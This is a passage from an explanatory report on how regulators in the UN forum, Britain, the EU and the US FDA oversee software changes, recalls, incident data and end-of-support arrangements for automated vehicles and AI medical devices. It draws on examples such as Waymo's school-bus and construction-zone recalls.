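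A score of 0.883 is good, but crashes are rare. Suppose a company sets an alarm that catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal trips, which is roughly what that score allows. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million trips include 100 crashes. The alarm flags 80 of them, along with almost 200,000 normal trips. A company could use such an indicator to check whether its fleet has begun to follow other vehicles more closely since the last update, but not to identify which trips were dangerous. The test also used human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in different ways.

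Somebody with the authority to act on these figures has to receive them. An operator should assign this role in its safety management system, the standing procedures it uses to find and control risks. Those procedures should name the person who can stop the service at a weekend, as well as the committee that reviews the figures during the week.

### When a change needs new approval

Regulators cannot reassess a car after every code change, but they need to know when its maker replaces the driving software. Carmakers mostly avoid the kind of machine that worried Matthias, one that rewrites its own rules during use. According to a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated automotive safety systems do not learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which engineers must validate and assess again before they install it under UN rules on software updates.

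The Netherlands has proposed that regulators examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that model updates would not need new approval. Safety fixes would reach the road sooner, but the approach would depend heavily on the company following its own procedures. Waymo's and Uber's experience suggests that a company can miss the effect of a change that looked harmless.

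Another weakness of a threshold for new approval is that ten updates may each be too small to trigger a review but together make the vehicle drive quite differently from the version the regulator approved. A regulator could catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it assessed instead of the one just before it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulation has written two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation for countries, including the United States, that decide for themselves how to put it into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, established the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions.

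Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Both texts put less weight on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. They rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Gardner (2026) adds in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, report safety incidents and failures, and fit equipment that records relevant data. European Union approval rules already require a safety management system and reports of data from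 vehicles in use, according to EUR-Lex.

Much of the detail is still undecided. The forum expects to adopt its guidance in March 2027, and a new working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The group's topics include updates and the thresholds for them, data storage, monitoring in service and remote assistance. Britain has suggested possible new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive, which would directly address the San Francisco problem. Britain has also found that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements. Until the group fixes that, an approval authority may have to decide for itself what counts as compliance.

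The wording of the guidance can also affect how early a regulator learns of a problem. One proposed edit, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete references to an identified reduction in safety margins from the text on performance problems within a system's declared operating domain. The narrower rule would spare regulators some false alarms, but a shrinking margin is the kind of sign that leading indicators are meant to detect.

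### Monitoring in Britain

Britain's scheme gives the government a more direct role after release. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and report on it each year. The government could suspend or withdraw an authorisation because of what it learns. The Act's inspectors, who do not assign blame, could look beyond one company, so if they found a cause in one fleet, other companies could check their own fleets for it.

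The ten draft safety principles of 17 June 2026, listed in National Law Review, describe what the government would look for. Vehicles should, among other things, obey temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks, adapt to the weather, respond safely to instructions from emergency services, and drive themselves only within their design limits. According to Mondaq, the final statement is expected to guide the assessment of vehicles after deployment as well as before.

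Two of the principles are particularly relevant to change. Under the one on limits, a vehicle should recognise what its driving system is capable of, which could cover the effect of a muddy sensor. Another requires comparisons with human drivers to use representative places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company could not justify a service in Glasgow with its record in Phoenix alone. But the principles concern vehicles, so they do not specify who cleans the sensor or retrains the remote assistants. The rules for licensed operators, which the government has not yet written, will have to do that.

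### Changes that a medical regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device seek approval for future changes at the same time as for the device itself. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for AI devices two years later. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

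Suppose the developers of Ryan and colleagues' diabetes software used such a plan. It might let them retrain the software every year on data from new clinics, provided that the new version detected at least as many high-risk patients in a fixed test and did no worse for any ethnic group. If they wanted the software to recommend drugs, they would need to apply again, because that would change the device's purpose.

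This makes clear what will trigger new approval before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute it. It works less well for changes that come from outside the software. A plan to retrain the software does not stop doctors from relying on it more each year or losing skill, as may have happened in the colonoscopy study. A test on stored records cannot detect either change.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Britain's Act | FDA change plans |
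|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator assesses | The maker's safety management and safety case | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The device and a plan for changing it |
| How it deals with later change | The maker monitors and reports; the group is still discussing update thresholds | The government monitors and can withdraw authorisation | Changes within the plan go ahead; significant changes outside it need a new application |
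| Status in late 2026 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Mostly not in force | In use |

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, relies more on reports after incidents. In 2026 it sought to reinstate its incident reporting rules for another three years, with streamlined requirements to reduce the burden on companies, according to its notice. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on remote assistance and on maintenance and monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027.

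These regimes establish what companies must or should do. No one has yet compared fleets under different regimes in a way that could show which regime prevents more accidents, and two of the three in the table are too new to have produced results.

### Two recalls and what they missed

Waymo's recalls are a better test of whether a fix works, because its cars kept meeting the same hazards afterwards. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. It had already updated the whole fleet by 17 November. Eight weeks after that update, in the Austin incident, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

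The cause is still uncertain, but the car did stop at first, and a software update could not prevent a mistake by the agent. Waymo may have fixed only the software part of a joint system. An engineer who treated the recall as a change to the whole safety argument would also have asked how often agents misjudge school buses, and whether a car should ever pass one based on a single answer.

The June 2026 recall of about 3,900 cars concerned closed construction zones on freeways. Three Waymos entered such a zone five months later, which raises a similar doubt about this recall.

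In a software recall, a company can update every car in a fleet within days, whereas some owners never bring their cars in for a conventional recall. However, the completion rate measures only how many cars have the new software, so even a rate of 100% doesn't show that the software works.

If a system handles *n* independent cases without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the hypothetical taxis now misread fewer than one closure in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake, which would take a month at 100 closures a night. Someone outside the software would have to count the mistakes. If the company installs another update during that month, it may have to restart the count.

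A regulator could therefore keep a recall open until the company reports enough successful encounters. It could also limit the cars' operating domain until then, because a failed repair could be dangerous in a construction zone.

### Who holds the record

After an accident, people need to know whether a person or the system was driving, and which version of the system was in use. Mondaq's list of evidence for lorry operators includes the feature in use, the timing of any demand to take over, the condition of the sensors, the software version, earlier faults, maintenance history and the decisions behind the journey.

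Usually no single party has all of this evidence. The maker is likely to hold the driving data and the software version, while the operator has the cleaning records and the messages about postponing an update. A remote assistant's employer may have the picture she saw. A court that gets only the maker's data could see that the sensor was dirty but not why the lorry left the depot. Each party also has a reason to produce the records that suggest someone else was responsible.

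In an example from Mondaq's guide, an automated lorry asks its user to take over on a motorway, she does not respond, and there is an accident. Investigators may need to reconstruct, second by second, when the demand began, whether she could perceive it and when her time ran out. A few seconds could decide whether a British driver keeps her immunity. In September 2026, Canada, three European countries and a road-safety group pointed out that the UN text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, and they want it to specify that an early notice does not count.

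UN rules would require vehicles to record relevant data, but recording it does not give an injured person access to it. In Britain, insurers' access was still unsettled in late September 2026, when Mondaq expected another government consultation soon. An insurer can at least negotiate with a carmaker, but a driver facing prosecution needs a right to a copy of the data, preferably before the carmaker or operator can overwrite it.

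### When the maker fails or ends support

All of these arrangements assume that the maker is still in business. When the American carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, a leasing company that had agreed to buy about 3,000 of its cars learned that it could not simply move the cars to a server that Fisker did not own. The cars were not self-driving, but the problem would be worse for vehicles whose safety depends on updates and remote assistants.

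The EU's revised product rules can make a manufacturer liable for failing to provide a safety update that was within its control. This gives a solvent company a reason to keep supporting old products, but an injured person may recover little from a bankrupt one unless it had insurance. Another firm could take over the software, but if it substantially modified the product, it could become liable as the manufacturer, which may discourage the firms best able to help.

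Britain requires self-driving entities to be financially sound, but if one failed and no other company took its place, the government would presumably have to withdraw its vehicles' authorisation. The owner of a car with manual controls could still drive it, but a taxi company whose vehicles have no steering wheel could not operate them. A hospital whose software supplier failed might keep using the software because nobody had told it to stop.

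Before approving a system, regulators could ask for a plan for the end of support. It might include money for a final period of support, a copy of the software that a successor could use, and a date after which the automated feature switches off safely. Someone would also have to keep the records for 25 years, because some injured people have that long to claim under EU rules, and many start-ups will not last 25 years.
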